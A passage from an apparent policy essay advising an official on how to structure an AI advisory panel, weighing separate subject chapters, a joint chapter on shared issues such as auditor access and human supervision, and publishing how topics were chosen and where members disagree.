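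A panel can give each subject its own chapter, which is the arrangement closest to the first International AI Safety Report. The IPCC does something similar on a larger scale, with working groups on the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. Separate chapters let specialists write about what they know. A majority also cannot easily displace a chapter that the panel's founding rules guarantee, and readers notice if one disappears. When Bengio and colleagues later dropped bias, they added a note saying that the scope had narrowed.

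People writing separate chapters may ignore one another. The official can reduce this risk by requiring a joint chapter on matters that affect both groups, such as access for auditors, failures of human supervision and the conflict between monitoring and privacy. The panel should also publish how it chose its subjects and, where members disagree, set out the competing views and the basis for each, as Tucker and colleagues recommended for the UN.

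For a standing body that advises on AI in general, the best default is probably a single panel that writes separate chapters and a joint chapter. A single urgent question, such as whether to allow the release of a particular model, calls for a smaller group of specialists in that question. Before appointing anyone, the official can test either design by working out which members would write the answer to an awkward question, such as whether companies should store users' conversations.
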